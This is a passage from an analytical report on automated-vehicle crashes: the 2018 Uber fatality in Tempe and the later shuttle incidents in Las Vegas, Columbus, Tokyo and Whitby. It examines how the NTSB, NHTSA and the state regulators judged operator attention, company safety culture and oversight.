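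The official estimate is therefore conservative. A driver who braked at the latest moment it gives would have stopped about 50 feet before reaching Herzberg's path.

It is less certain whether a real driver would have used the time well. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague, dressed in dark clothes and holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there, so this shows only that the street lighting was adequate. The road looks much darker in the car's video, and Herzberg appears about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found visibility considerably better than the video suggests.

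Green concludes in *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the police and NTSB investigations, that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg. That is plausible for a driver who first noticed her after the curve and was slow to decide what she was doing. Someone who took three seconds to brake from that point would have reached her at about 24 mph. But a collision at that speed would have been much less violent than one at 39 mph, and a driver who only eased off the accelerator earlier would have given her more time to get across. The NTSB allowed for such a collision when it concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

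### How Uber supervised its operators

Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017 and began training as an event tagger, the assistant who took notes beside the driver. She began working alone on 25 October, as the company was moving to one operator per car. Operators working alone also had to log events on a tablet, which allowed entries of one or two touches while the car was moving. After a takeover, two icons appeared for ten seconds, and the operator was supposed to press one, if possible, to show whether the situation had been hazardous.

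This extra work made the job harder in general, but the log shows that it was not the immediate distraction in Tempe. Losing the colleague probably mattered more. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would certainly have noticed a television programme playing. Uber also relied on operators to report colleagues who broke its rules, and an operator working alone has no one in the car to report them.

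Reviewing cabin video could have replaced some of that scrutiny. Uber told the NTSB that managers spot-checked the video at random, but it could not document how often. It acknowledged that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Uber had 16 supervisors for its 254 operators in Tempe. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

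Uber knew that operators used their phones, because it caught 18 of them on video between April 2017 and February 2018. Its disciplinary rules classed phone use in a moving car as a critical violation, punishable by dismissal, but it dismissed nine of the operators and retrained the other nine. The figure is a poor measure of how common the habit was, because Uber mostly looked at video when it already suspected something. But after finding 18 cases with so little checking, Uber should have checked more.

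Uber had given Vasquez a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether an operator watched the road.

Poor training does not easily explain the crash. Vasquez had completed a three-week course in the classroom, on a closed track and on the road, and had since driven the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB ruled out her licence, her experience and her knowledge of the ADS as factors. It also ruled out fatigue, because she had had time to sleep for seven hours before her shift and had been driving for about 45 minutes. It excluded impairment on weaker evidence. A police specialist examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a blood test, and Uber did not carry out the drug test that its own policy required after a crash.

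That omission was one of several. Uber's policy required operators to take drug tests before being hired and at random, but Vasquez had never taken one. The division had no formal safety plan and no safety department. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager, so one person was responsible for both running the test programme and judging its risks. IEEE Spectrum reports that Uber had no guiding safety document and instead encouraged staff to follow company values such as "We have a bias for action and accountability".

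Uber's earlier crash record may have been falsely reassuring. From September 2016 to March 2018, its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents under automated control. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. In the remaining two, a test car struck a bent bollard that leaned into its lane, and an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. This record contained almost no information about whether an operator would catch a rare and serious mistake, but a manager could have read it as evidence that the software was seldom at fault.

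### What Arizona required

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had opened the state's roads to these tests by executive order in August 2015. According to the NTSB, Executive Order 2015-09 allowed automated vehicles to operate with or without a person inside. Its only operating requirement was that someone, in the vehicle or elsewhere, be able to direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. Companies did not have to apply to run tests.

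The order also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee. The state's transport department, ADOT, had a seat on the committee and described its purpose as working out how best to advance the operation of these vehicles. The committee met only twice. IEEE Spectrum reports that a committee representative told investigators that many other states' laws stifled innovation without adding much safety. Neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any information from companies to monitor their tests.

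Ducey issued a second order, 2018-04, on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required companies testing without anyone on board to send the transport department a written statement that their vehicles met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a minimal risk condition, and satisfied the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. Companies could send the statement up to 60 days after testing began, and the department had no process for checking that it was true.

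A company testing a vehicle with a person on board had only to obey existing law and the department's policies, so Uber filed nothing. The order treated the operator's presence as a sufficient safeguard and did not require the company to explain how it would keep that person attentive.

Two days after the crash, a department spokesman told Fox News that no changes to the testing rules were imminent (Gastelu, 2018, *After deadly Uber crash, Arizona DOT confirms no changes*). On 26 March Ducey directed the department to suspend Uber's tests indefinitely. Fox 5 New York's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars* quotes his letter to the company's chief executive, in which he called the crash video "disturbing and alarming". Other companies could continue to test as Uber had. In October Ducey set up an institute to research automated vehicles and propose policy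 on them.

The NTSB found in November 2019 that Arizona had still not changed its testing requirements, and made two recommendations. It asked the state to require an application from every developer, with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention and with measures to prevent crashes or make them less severe (H-19-49). It also asked the state to have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit (H-19-50). The NTSB (2019) wrote to Ducey on 11 December and requested an answer within 90 days.

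It is unclear whether Arizona answered, or whether it ever adopted either measure. The Arizona Legislature's *HB2813* (2021) added terms such as "dynamic driving task" to the state's transport code, but defining the technology in law is not the same as reviewing a company's test plan. Arizona has also continued to promote its regulatory environment, which Arizona DOT (2025) listed with the climate and the proving grounds among the reasons for choosing the state, in a presentation on its experience.

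### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its public-road tests the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It commissioned an outside review, conducted its own, and resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December. The NTSB compared the new programme with the old one in detail, and the table lists the main differences.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
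| People in the car | One | Two |
| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Test area | Routes in five locations | A one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off in automated mode | On |
| ADS response to an emergency | One-second delay, then hard braking only if it would prevent a collision | Immediate braking, even if only to reduce the impact |
| Object's earlier positions after a new classification | Discarded | Kept |
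| Pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk | No goal assigned | Crossing is a possible goal |
| Checks on attention | Recorded video, seldom reviewed | Live alerts, with reports to a supervisor |
| Driving limit | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |

The lower speed was probably the most dependable of these changes, because it works whatever the software or the operator does. It also made the other changes easier. Uber reported that dropping action suppression had not increased false alarms, but this was at 25 mph, and the company would have had to show the same result again before returning to faster roads.

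Uber's evidence for the new software was a simulation of the Tempe crash. A version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the impact. This indicates that Uber had fixed the faults that the crash exposed, but not how the software would handle a different unusual case. Uber still needed its operators for such cases.

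Uber retrained its test operators, requiring at least 30 hours of instruction before they could operate a car, and made each of them sign the phone policy. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. A new safety department, independent of the engineers developing the system, took over operator training. Its leaders had long experience in safety management and began building a safety management system (SMS), which Uber expected to take four to five years.

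The NTSB thought that these organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, but said only that they began to address the deficiencies. Its one recommendation to Uber, H-19-52, was to finish the SMS. According to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB closed that recommendation in April 2024, after another developer had acquired the division.

### The finding on probable cause

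The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency, and it traced all three failings to the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

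Green calls this ordering astonishing given the evidence that precedes it. The investigators had explained that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation, and had described the operator's long glances as a typical effect of complacency. Uber had put her in that position and removed the colleague who might have helped, and it had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash than she did. Green suspects that investigators follow an old convention in transport safety, in which the event closest to the accident becomes the probable cause and everything earlier merely contributes. Under that convention, the probable cause tends to be something the person at the controls did or failed to do.

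His argument is persuasive about the company but less so about the operator. He describes her behaviour as an inevitable result of her circumstances. Complacency helps explain why she felt safe looking away, but it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The streaming began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she had not drifted into it during a dull drive. After 73 uneventful laps, she may have believed that streaming was safe, but she also knew that Uber prohibited it. Green notes that she said she was using a work messaging application. The dispute over what she was doing bears on the criminal charge prosecutors later brought.

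He also faults the ADS for not giving her a timely request to take over, which he considers a basic feature of Level 3 automation. Uber was developing a Level 4 system and had told its operators to watch for hazards themselves, so she had no good reason to wait for a request. The lack of an early warning was a weakness in the test's design, and Uber was responsible for it.

Members of the board described the crash as more than one person's failure. Robert Sumwalt, the chairman, called it "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was predictable. He accused both Vasquez and Uber's management of complacency, in management's case because the company had dropped the second operator when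 everything seemed to be going well.

By regulation, the NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. The wording still affected how the public heard about the crash. The headline of Arizona Public Radio's *Safety Agency Says Distracted Driver Caused Fatal Uber Crash In Tempe* (2019) attributes the crash only to the driver, although the article also describes the board's criticism of regulators.

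Although the probable cause emphasizes the operator, the NTSB asked nothing of operators in its six recommendations. It addressed one to Uber, two to Arizona, two to NHTSA and one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators, which it asked to urge other states to review test plans before issuing permits. A company that read only the probable cause might respond by hiring a more careful operator, but following the recommendations would require it to plan for even careful operators to look away.

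## The shuttle collision in Las Vegas, 2017

Even an attentive operator may be unable to prevent a crash if the controls are out of reach. On 8 November 2017, four months before the Tempe crash, a delivery truck slowly reversed into a stationary automated shuttle in downtown Las Vegas while the attendant waved at the driver to stop. The collision injured nobody, and both vehicles stayed in service. METRO Magazine's *NTSB completes Las Vegas autonomous shuttle crash investigation* (2019) quotes Kris Poland, of the NTSB's highway office, as saying that the agency would not normally investigate such a minor collision. It made an exception to examine how the shuttle had come onto public roads and what the operator, the manufacturer and the city had each done.

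The shuttle was a Navya Arma, a battery-powered vehicle with 11 seats and no steering wheel or pedals. It was on its first day of carrying passengers, on a 0.6-mile loop with only right turns.

### The sequence of events

The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the manufacturer's incident report, which investigators checked against video from the shuttle. Just after noon, the shuttle turned onto South 6th Street carrying seven passengers and the attendant. Ahead of it, a truck with a 38-foot trailer was backing into an alley on the left. As the trailer swung into the alley, the front of the truck came back towards the shuttle.

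The shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 metres and tracked it continuously. The shuttle began to slow at 30 metres, on course to stop 3 metres away, the distance its software kept from any obstacle. At 3.1 metres, with the shuttle moving at about half a mile per hour, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The truck kept coming, and eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit the shuttle's left front corner and pushed a fibreglass panel out of place.

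The truck covered 3 metres in 11 seconds, an average of about 0.6 mph, or roughly a fifth of walking pace. Everyone in the shuttle could see that a collision was coming. The attendant hit the window with his palm, and he and the passengers waved.

### What the attendant could do

The attendant had some controls within reach and others in storage:

| Response | Control | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|
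| Stop and switch on the hazard lights | Button on the wall | Yes |
| Call the manufacturer's control centre | Intercom button | Yes |
| Sound the horn | Hand-held controller | No |
| Move the shuttle out of the way | Hand-held controller | No |

The controller, which resembled one for a video game, was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. To move the shuttle, the attendant would have had to fetch it, press a button to enter manual mode and check that the road behind was clear. He would then have had to steer while holding down another button, because releasing it applied the emergency brake. He would presumably also have had to undo his own emergency stop, which had switched off the motor.

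Eleven seconds is far longer than Google's test drivers usually needed to respond to an alert, but those drivers had the controls in front of them. The attendant told investigators that he had considered manual mode but had very little time, and that the mode was not intended for emergencies. Keolis, the transit company that employed him, confirmed to the NTSB that this was its policy. Keeping the controller within reach instead of in the compartment would have given him more time to use it, but the policy would still have discouraged him from doing so.

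He knew how to use the controller. His ordinary duties included driving the shuttle by hand on and off a tow truck, around the storage yard and past obstacles that blocked its route. He had a commercial licence and had driven 40-foot coaches for about three years. The NTSB dates his first ten days of shuttle training to January 2018, which must be a mistake because the crash had already happened. January 2017 is more likely, since a presentation by the City of Las Vegas (2019) shows that the first, smaller pilot of the shuttle began that month. He trained further with French engineers in the three weeks before the collision. More practice with the controller would have made little difference while it was in the compartment.

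Giving the attendant a horn might have been enough, because the truck driver was looking the other way for part of the time and could not have seen anyone wave then. But it is unclear whether the shuttle's automatic horn had already sounded. Jalopnik's *Las Vegas' Driverless Shuttle Is Back In Service* (2017) quotes a report in which a Keolis representative said that this horn sounded when objects came too close, and that it had done so before the crash. A journalist on board did not hear it, and the truck driver told investigators that he had no warning. The shuttle's recorder picked up some kind of signal before the impact, but that could also have been the truck's reversing alarm, which was working when investigators tested it four days later. If the automatic horn did sound, the case for giving the attendant one is weaker, although a person can sound a horn earlier and keep sounding it.

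### Why nobody drove the shuttle from Lyon

Navya, the manufacturer, staffed a control centre in Lyon around the clock. Employees there could watch the shuttle's data and video live, and the attendant could talk to them through the intercom. The Lyon staff could also have driven the shuttle remotely, but according to the NTSB, Navya did not do this because the network delay made it unsafe.

That was a sensible general rule, and remote driving later led to collisions in robotaxi tests. In this case the delay would have mattered little, since even a full second would have let the truck come only about 30 centimetres closer. It would have been harder to get someone in France to understand the situation and check the road behind the shuttle within 11 seconds. The intercom let the attendant report faults and get advice, but it was too slow for an emergency that the attendant already understood.

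### Why stopping was not enough

Stopping prevents a vehicle from driving into someone, but another vehicle can still hit it. In Tempe, a timely stop would have saved Elaine Herzberg because she was walking across the car's path. In Las Vegas, the shuttle stopped in the path of a truck whose driver was still manoeuvring.

The 3-metre rule works well for a parked car or a queue at a traffic light. It fails when the obstacle is moving towards the shuttle, because the gap keeps shrinking after the shuttle stops. The shuttle's software had tracked the obstacle continuously, unlike Uber's in Tempe, but it still stopped the shuttle at the distance it kept from any stationary object.

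The shuttle could have stopped much farther from the truck. It slowed over about 27 metres, from 30 metres away to 3. If it had braked just as gently as soon as it detected the truck, it would have stopped roughly 18 metres away, probably leaving the driver enough space. A shuttle that kept 18 metres from everything would be impractical in city traffic, so the software would have needed to recognise a reversing truck as a special case.

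The attendant could also have stopped the shuttle earlier. He told investigators that he had noticed the truck backing up as the shuttle moved along the street, and had felt the shuttle slow down. Nothing looked wrong at that point, because a shuttle that is going to stop too close to a truck slows down in the same way as one that will leave enough room. An unnecessary emergency stop can also injure passengers. By the time the attendant could see that the gap was too small, the shuttle had almost stopped, and pressing his button could only complete the stop.

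After that, the remaining option was to back away. Jeff Zurschmeide, the journalist on board, wrote in Digital Trends' *I was on the self-driving bus that crashed in Vegas* that he looked behind the shuttle and saw about 20 feet of empty street. At its average pace, the truck would have taken about 20 more seconds to cover that distance. He thought most human drivers would have reversed, or at least sounded the horn. The Arma was symmetrical and could travel with either end in front, but in automated mode it could only follow its mapped path.

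### What the truck driver expected

The truck driver had delivered to businesses in downtown Las Vegas for at least 15 years. He told investigators that his truck was too long to enter the alley from the other end and that he normally backed in. He saw the shuttle turn into the street and knew it was automated because he had seen it on test runs, though never on this street.

*Can We Trust Autonomous Vehicles?* (Park, 2019), a commentary for truck operators, reprints part of the truck driver's interview. He checked the nose of his truck against the parked cars, glanced right and saw the shuttle halfway down the street. He assumed it would stop a reasonable distance from a reversing truck. Then he looked left, made eye contact with a pedestrian in the alley and waited for him to clear it. When he turned back to the right, he hit the shuttle.

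The truck driver also said the shuttle was on his blind side. Investigators put the truck back in position with objects the size of the shuttle beside it, and found that parts of these objects were visible from the driver's seat, through the windows and in the mirrors. He could therefore have seen the shuttle if he had looked right again before continuing. Police cited him for improper backing because the alley was one-way, for exiting traffic only.

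The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was the truck driver backing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away for him to finish. The contributing cause was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency.

Park objects that the driver behaved as drivers always have, and that the board faulted him for expecting the shuttle to act as a human driver would have. He thinks the programmers bear some of the responsibility, because the shuttle detected the truck but did not move out of its way. This criticism is fair. The driver's expectation could contribute to the crash only because the shuttle stopped too close to him, yet the finding omits the software's stopping distance. But Park goes too far in treating the attendant's failure to reverse as a bigger problem than the driver's assumption, since the attendant's employer had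 stowed the controls and told him they were not for emergencies.

### The city's account

Within hours, the city wrote in a blog post that the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do", because its sensors had registered the truck and it had stopped. The city added that the same sensors on the truck would have prevented the accident. Gov1's *Truck Backs Into Las Vegas Self-Driving Shuttle on Day 1* (2017) reproduced the post. News outlets repeated the city's explanation the same day, and *Self-Driving Bus Crashes on its First Day in Las Vegas* (Vanian, 2017), in Fortune, quoted the post at length. A Keolis statement also stressed that the shuttle was at a stop and that the truck driver was responsible.

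The city was right that the shuttle followed its programming and that the truck driver made the larger mistake, and the NTSB's probable cause supports the second point. But the city's account assumes the shuttle had nothing more to do once it stopped, and does not mention the attendant. The NTSB's contributing cause concerns the 11 seconds after the stop, when the attendant, whose job was to intervene, was unable to.

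The omission may reflect how people thought of the attendant's role. Digital Trends compared him to a lift operator, who does not really need to be there but makes passengers more comfortable. Navya's training booklet listed many duties for him besides supervising the shuttle, including welcoming passengers, operating the doors, reporting errors and looking after people inside and outside.

In its 2019 presentation on the lessons of the pilot, the City of Las Vegas listed three things it would do differently: contact the police, the fire service and other emergency responders earlier, find a solution for managing the kerb, and educate drivers who share the road with the shuttle. Better kerb management might have kept a truck from backing across the route, and education might have taught its driver not to rely on the shuttle to respond correctly. Neither measure would have helped an attendant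 deal with a driver who made a mistake anyway.

### Who was responsible for what

Four organisations ran the pilot. Navya built the shuttle, wrote the training booklet and monitored the vehicle from Lyon. Keolis employed the attendants, ran the service, obtained the permits and tested the shuttle for three weeks before passengers boarded. AAA, the motoring club, sponsored the pilot and surveyed its riders. Navya, Keolis and AAA planned the route, with advice from the city. Navya, AAA and the city all required an attendant on board who could intervene.

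Responsibility for the attendant's ability to intervene was less clear. Navya had put the horn on the controller, and Keolis's policy was not to use the controller in emergencies. AAA and the city had asked for an attendant and for passengers to wear seat belts, but it is not evident that either asked what the attendant could do beyond pressing a button. Three weeks of tests could easily have missed the problem, because where the controller was stored mattered only when the shuttle had to move or make a noise quickly. A short staged drill with a vehicle reversing towards the shuttle would have exposed it.

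The NTSB named none of these organisations in its probable cause or contributing cause, and it made no recommendations. In its Tempe report four months later, it named both Uber and Arizona's transport department as contributors. The minor damage in Las Vegas may explain the difference, but the attendant's lack of access resulted just as much from his employer's decisions.

### What Nevada and NHTSA approved

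Unlike Arizona, Nevada required a company to apply before testing with a person on board. Keolis applied to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles on 2 August 2017 and received a one-year licence five days later. According to the NTSB, the company had to affirm on the application form that the vehicle was safe and could alert the operator to take control if the technology failed. If no operator was on board, the vehicle had to be able to reach a minimal risk condition instead.

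The licence limited the shuttle to urban streets and excluded complex urban environments, highways, residential areas and unpaved or unmarked roads. It prohibited driving in fog, snow or ice, but did not prohibit driving at night or in rain. These conditions define an operational design domain (ODD) and did not cover the attendant's controls. The shuttle was apparently within its ODD when the truck hit it.

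The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* requires the human operator in a test to sit where they can take "immediate manual control", and to be able to do so if the system fails or in any "other emergency". An attendant who must first open a compartment to reach the controls hardly meets that description. However, the NTSB did not find that Keolis had broken the law, and the company might have argued that the rule did not apply. In June 2017 the governor had signed the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017), which lets a vehicle designed for Level 4 or 5 operate with no human operator on board if it can reach a minimal risk condition after a failure.

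Under that act, a complete stop can count as a minimal risk condition. The shuttle had stopped when the truck hit it, so a vehicle can meet this standard and still need someone to move it. The Nevada Legislature also removed the operator's duty to monitor the vehicle's safe operation and the department's duty to set minimum safety standards for automated vehicles. It barred local governments from imposing their own requirements, so a city had to seek any extra safeguards through its agreements with the companies.

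NHTSA had to approve the shuttle's import because it had no steering wheel or pedals and so did not meet federal standards. Keolis stated in its application that trained attendants would always be on board, in a position to take control if needed, and that the shuttle was fully equipped for manual driving. NHTSA approved the import on 18 September 2017, on conditions that included reporting crashes and near misses within 24 hours. Less than two months later, the attendant was not in a position to take control when he needed to. The equipment Keolis had described was on board, so a regulator would have discovered the problem only by asking where the controller was kept or watching an attendant use it.

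### The new storage policy

After the crash, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout. This was an easy change, and it put the horn within reach. The NTSB does not report any change to the policy that manual mode was not for emergencies, and an attendant who still believed that might hesitate to move the shuttle even with the controller in hand. Some caution was reasonable, since driving a shuttle with a hand-held controller can be dangerous too, as later crashes showed, but sounding the horn carried no such risk.

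## Shuttle injuries in Columbus, Tokyo and Whitby, 2020–2021

Three shuttle incidents in 2020 and 2021 hurt people while an attendant was on board and had access to the controls. All three vehicles were small electric buses that normally ran at low speeds.

| | Columbus, Ohio | Tokyo | Whitby, Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 February 2020 | 26 August 2021 | 16 December 2021 |
| Vehicle | EasyMile EZ10 | Toyota e-Palette | Local Motors Olli |
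| Mode | Automated | Operator controlling speed, automatic braking active | Manual |
| Speed | 7.1 mph | 1–2 km/h at impact, according to Toyota's president | Not given by police |
| Person hurt | Passenger | Pedestrian | Attendant |
| Injury | Minor | Cuts and bruises | Critical |

### The sudden stop in Columbus

Smart Columbus, the city's transport technology programme, opened the Linden LEAP shuttle service in February 2020. Two shuttles from EasyMile, a French manufacturer, ran on a 2.9-mile route through a residential neighbourhood, with attendants from the local company EmpowerBus. Smart Columbus' *Putting Safety Management Plan into Practice* (2024) reports that the programme ran 115 safety and operational tests and held tabletop exercises before the launch. EasyMile said the attendants had access to the driving controls at all times, as Shepardson (2020) reported for Reuters.

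On 20 February, a shuttle carrying two passengers and an attendant pulled away from a stop, reached 7.1 mph and braked abruptly. A 44-year-old woman fell from her seat and sought medical attention, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). *Investigation Blames Steering 'Deviation' For Linden LEAP Incident* (Holmes, 2020) describes her injuries as minor.

EasyMile traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering, which Smart Columbus compared to a steering wheel slipping in a car. The shuttle stops when it breaks any of a set of rules called the safety chain, and the deviation broke one. Smart Columbus added that weight distribution and road conditions can have the same effect, and that the sensors sometimes pick up insects or another vehicle's exhaust. Smart Columbus did not explain in its account why the steering had deviated, or give the braking rate.

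The attendant could have done very little. Braking at 0.5 g, for example, would have stopped the shuttle from 7.1 mph in about two-thirds of a second and 3.4 feet. Google's test drivers took longer than that to respond to an alert. Even an attendant who responded in time would have had to hold on to the passenger or cancel a stop whose cause nobody on board could see.

An abrupt stop had already injured a 76-year-old man on an EasyMile shuttle in Utah in July 2019. The service then lowered its maximum speed, and EasyMile added signs warning of sudden stops. In Columbus, a city spokesperson said after the February incident that signs and attendants reminded passengers to hold on, but if those reminders were already in place that day, they did not prevent the injury.

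### NHTSA's power over imported shuttles

Five days after the passenger fell, NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states. The shuttles could still run empty, which EasyMile called a clear indication that NHTSA considered them safe for other road users. EasyMile's inference is plausible, but an empty shuttle that stops without warning can cause a rear-end collision. Columbus was already telling drivers to keep their distance for that reason.

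NHTSA could quickly stop the shuttles from carrying passengers, without first proving a defect and pursuing a recall, because they were imports that did not meet federal safety standards. eCFR's *Importation of Vehicles and Equipment* allows a company to import such a vehicle temporarily for research, demonstrations and a few other purposes. Most importers need NHTSA's written permission and may use the vehicle on public roads only on terms that NHTSA sets in writing. Breaking those terms voids the permission, obliges the importer to export the vehicle and can lead to a civil penalty.

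NHTSA had used the same power in 2018, when the transport company Transdev carried schoolchildren in Florida on an EZ10 it had imported for a different demonstration. NHTSA objected to the unapproved use and told Transdev to stop or risk a penalty and the loss of its permission. Transdev agreed to stop. NHTSA did not need to wait for a crash before acting.

NHTSA's power to suspend permission for a test depends on how the company obtained its vehicle, not on how dangerous the test is. Uber's Volvo met every federal standard, so there was no permission for NHTSA to suspend in Tempe, although the car was going six times as fast as the Columbus shuttle. A manufacturer of certified vehicles can also import a non-compliant one for research without a permission letter. This exception covers most such imports. In 2015, companies requested letters for 336 of 7,319 entries, according to NHTSA's *Reports,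 Forms and Record Keeping Requirements* (2018).

In that notice, NHTSA also listed what it would ask companies importing automated vehicles, including the vehicle's maximum speed, any earlier crashes, whether a trained operator will be on board, and whether that person can take immediate control. The answers might not have revealed that the controller in Las Vegas was stored away, and none of these questions directly concerns how sharply the vehicle brakes or what keeps passengers in their seats when it does.

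NHTSA could also require importers to report crashes, near misses and situations the ADS could not handle. It expected about five such reports a year from 75 importers. That seems very low for vehicles that EasyMile had programmed to stop for small discrepancies, although the estimate may exclude stops in which nobody was hurt. NHTSA expected to spend up to ten hours reviewing each application, which would let it read a company's description but hardly give it time to observe the service.

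The exemption programme has since grown. From 2016 to 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states, and in April 2025 it opened the programme to vehicles built in the United States (NHTSA, 2025). This gives the agency control over more non-compliant prototypes. But NHTSA also says that planned changes to the standards may make exemptions for individual vehicles unnecessary. If a shuttle without a steering wheel could meet the standards, its operator would no longer need an exemption that the agency can suspend, and NHTSA would need another quick way to stop a test.

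### Resuming service in the United States

In May 2020, NHTSA approved EasyMile's plan to resume carrying passengers. Fox Business's *US agency lets self-driving shuttle resume carrying people* reports that the plan had six corrective actions, and that NHTSA would also review a plan from each importer. EasyMile had to update the software, and the shuttle services had to install seat belts, stop passengers from standing and warn them about sudden stops. Attendants needed more training in passenger safety and emergencies. Smart Columbus also lists an alternative hand-held controller for the attendant and a way to measure attendants' performance.

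Seat belts were probably the most useful requirement, because they work whatever causes the stop. The benefit of the software update was less certain. EasyMile relaxed some rules in the safety chain, within what Smart Columbus called established safety limits, so that the shuttle would stop less often. This reduces falls, but the shuttle also keeps moving despite deviations that would previously have stopped it. Smart Columbus did not say how much larger those deviations could be, so an outsider cannot judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. In its statement that month, Smart Columbus (2020) said the changes would not entirely prevent sudden stops.

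The extra training taught attendants to spot things outside the shuttle that might make it stop. An attendant who notices a branch over the route can slow down or warn the passengers, but this would not have helped with a steering deviation. Attendants were also to remind passengers to keep their feet firmly on the floor (Wanek-Libman, 2020, *NHTSA approves EasyMile to resume passenger operations in the U.S.*). Passengers wearing seat belts depend much less on the attendant remembering to do this.

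Smart Columbus also convened an independent panel, which led it to change what attendants did after an incident. They were to leave the shuttle in place unless a supervisor or the police told them to move it, and then to drive it only in manual mode. They would also carry a warning triangle to place on the road, because a stopped shuttle is a hazard to traffic behind it. The programme first needed a new company to supply attendants, because EmpowerBus had closed during the pandemic.

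### The collision in the Paralympic village

The e-Palette bus carried people around the athletes' village at the Tokyo Games. At about 2 p.m. on 26 August 2021, one was turning right at a junction without traffic lights when it hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor. Kitazono was injured and missed his match. Police said his injuries would take about two weeks to heal, according to a news report carried by Yole Group.

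Toyota (2021) published an analysis four days later, which separates the actions of the bus from those of its operator.

| Stage | Bus | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the junction | Detected a person and stopped | |
| Setting off again | | Judged that it was safe and restarted the bus |
| Approaching the athlete | | Checked the surroundings and began to slow down |
| Just before impact | Detected the athlete and braked automatically | Applied the emergency brake |
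| Impact | Had not completely stopped | |

According to the police, the bus first stopped for a security guard near the junction, so the stop gave the operator no particular reason to worry about Kitazono. But *Toyota suspends Olympics buses after accident* (Payne, 2021) reports that the police also said the operator knew the athlete was there and thought he would stop. Unlike the Tempe operator, who was looking away, the Tokyo operator had apparently seen Kitazono and misjudged what he would do, in a village where many people could not see a bus coming. A camera that checked whether the operator was watching the road would not have detected this error.

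Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, said the operator was using a joystick and the bus was moving at about 1 or 2 km/h when it hit the athlete, according to BusinessLIVE's *Toyota ends use of self-driving car in Olympic Village after athlete* (2021). He also said the accident showed that autonomous vehicles were not yet realistic for normal roads. That may be true, but the collision is weak evidence for it because a person had restarted the bus and was controlling its speed.

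Toyota's analysis does not show whether the automatic braking came later than it should have, because it gives neither the distance at which the sensors detected Kitazono nor the speed of the bus at that moment. At 2 km/h, a bus braking at a gentle 2 m/s² stops in about 8 centimetres. Either Kitazono was almost touching the bus when the brakes took hold, or the bus was moving faster at that point and Toyoda's figure is only its speed near the end of the braking.

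Toyota divided responsibility for the accident among the pedestrian, the vehicle and the guides at the junction. The two guides could not watch everyone moving in every direction and had no adequate way to coordinate with the operators. Toyota concluded that pedestrians, operators and guides could not keep such a junction safe on their own. The company had an interest in spreading responsibility, but its description of the junction is plausible and supports the case for a safeguard that does not depend on the operator guessing what a pedestrian will do.

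Service resumed on 31 August. Operators now controlled acceleration, braking and stopping by hand, and the buses had more crew and louder warning sounds. The number of guides at junctions rose from 6 to more than 20. Some directed only vehicles and others only pedestrians, with a system that served as traffic lights.

More manual control might not have helped, since the operator was already controlling the speed when the bus hit Kitazono. The guides probably improved safety more, because they could hold back a bus even if its operator thought the way was clear. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Add Auditory-Warning Systems to AV Shuttles to Ensure Pedestrian Safety* (2023) bases its lesson on the louder warnings. These help a visually impaired person notice a quiet electric bus, but the person cannot tell from them whether it will give way, and someone on a pedestrian crossing has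 good reason to expect that it will.

### The police case and the safety investigation

In January 2022, Tokyo police referred the operator, a 39-year-old Toyota employee, to prosecutors on suspicion of negligent driving resulting in injury. Jiji Press' *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022) reports that he admitted the allegation. Referral leaves prosecutors to decide whether to charge, and it is unclear what they decided.

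The police classed the bus's technology as Level 2 and found no problem with the vehicle's functions or structure. This can be consistent with Toyota's account, because a bus can work as designed and still brake too late for a pedestrian whom its operator has misjudged. The police were looking for negligence, and their finding about the vehicle does not show that the service had enough safeguards.

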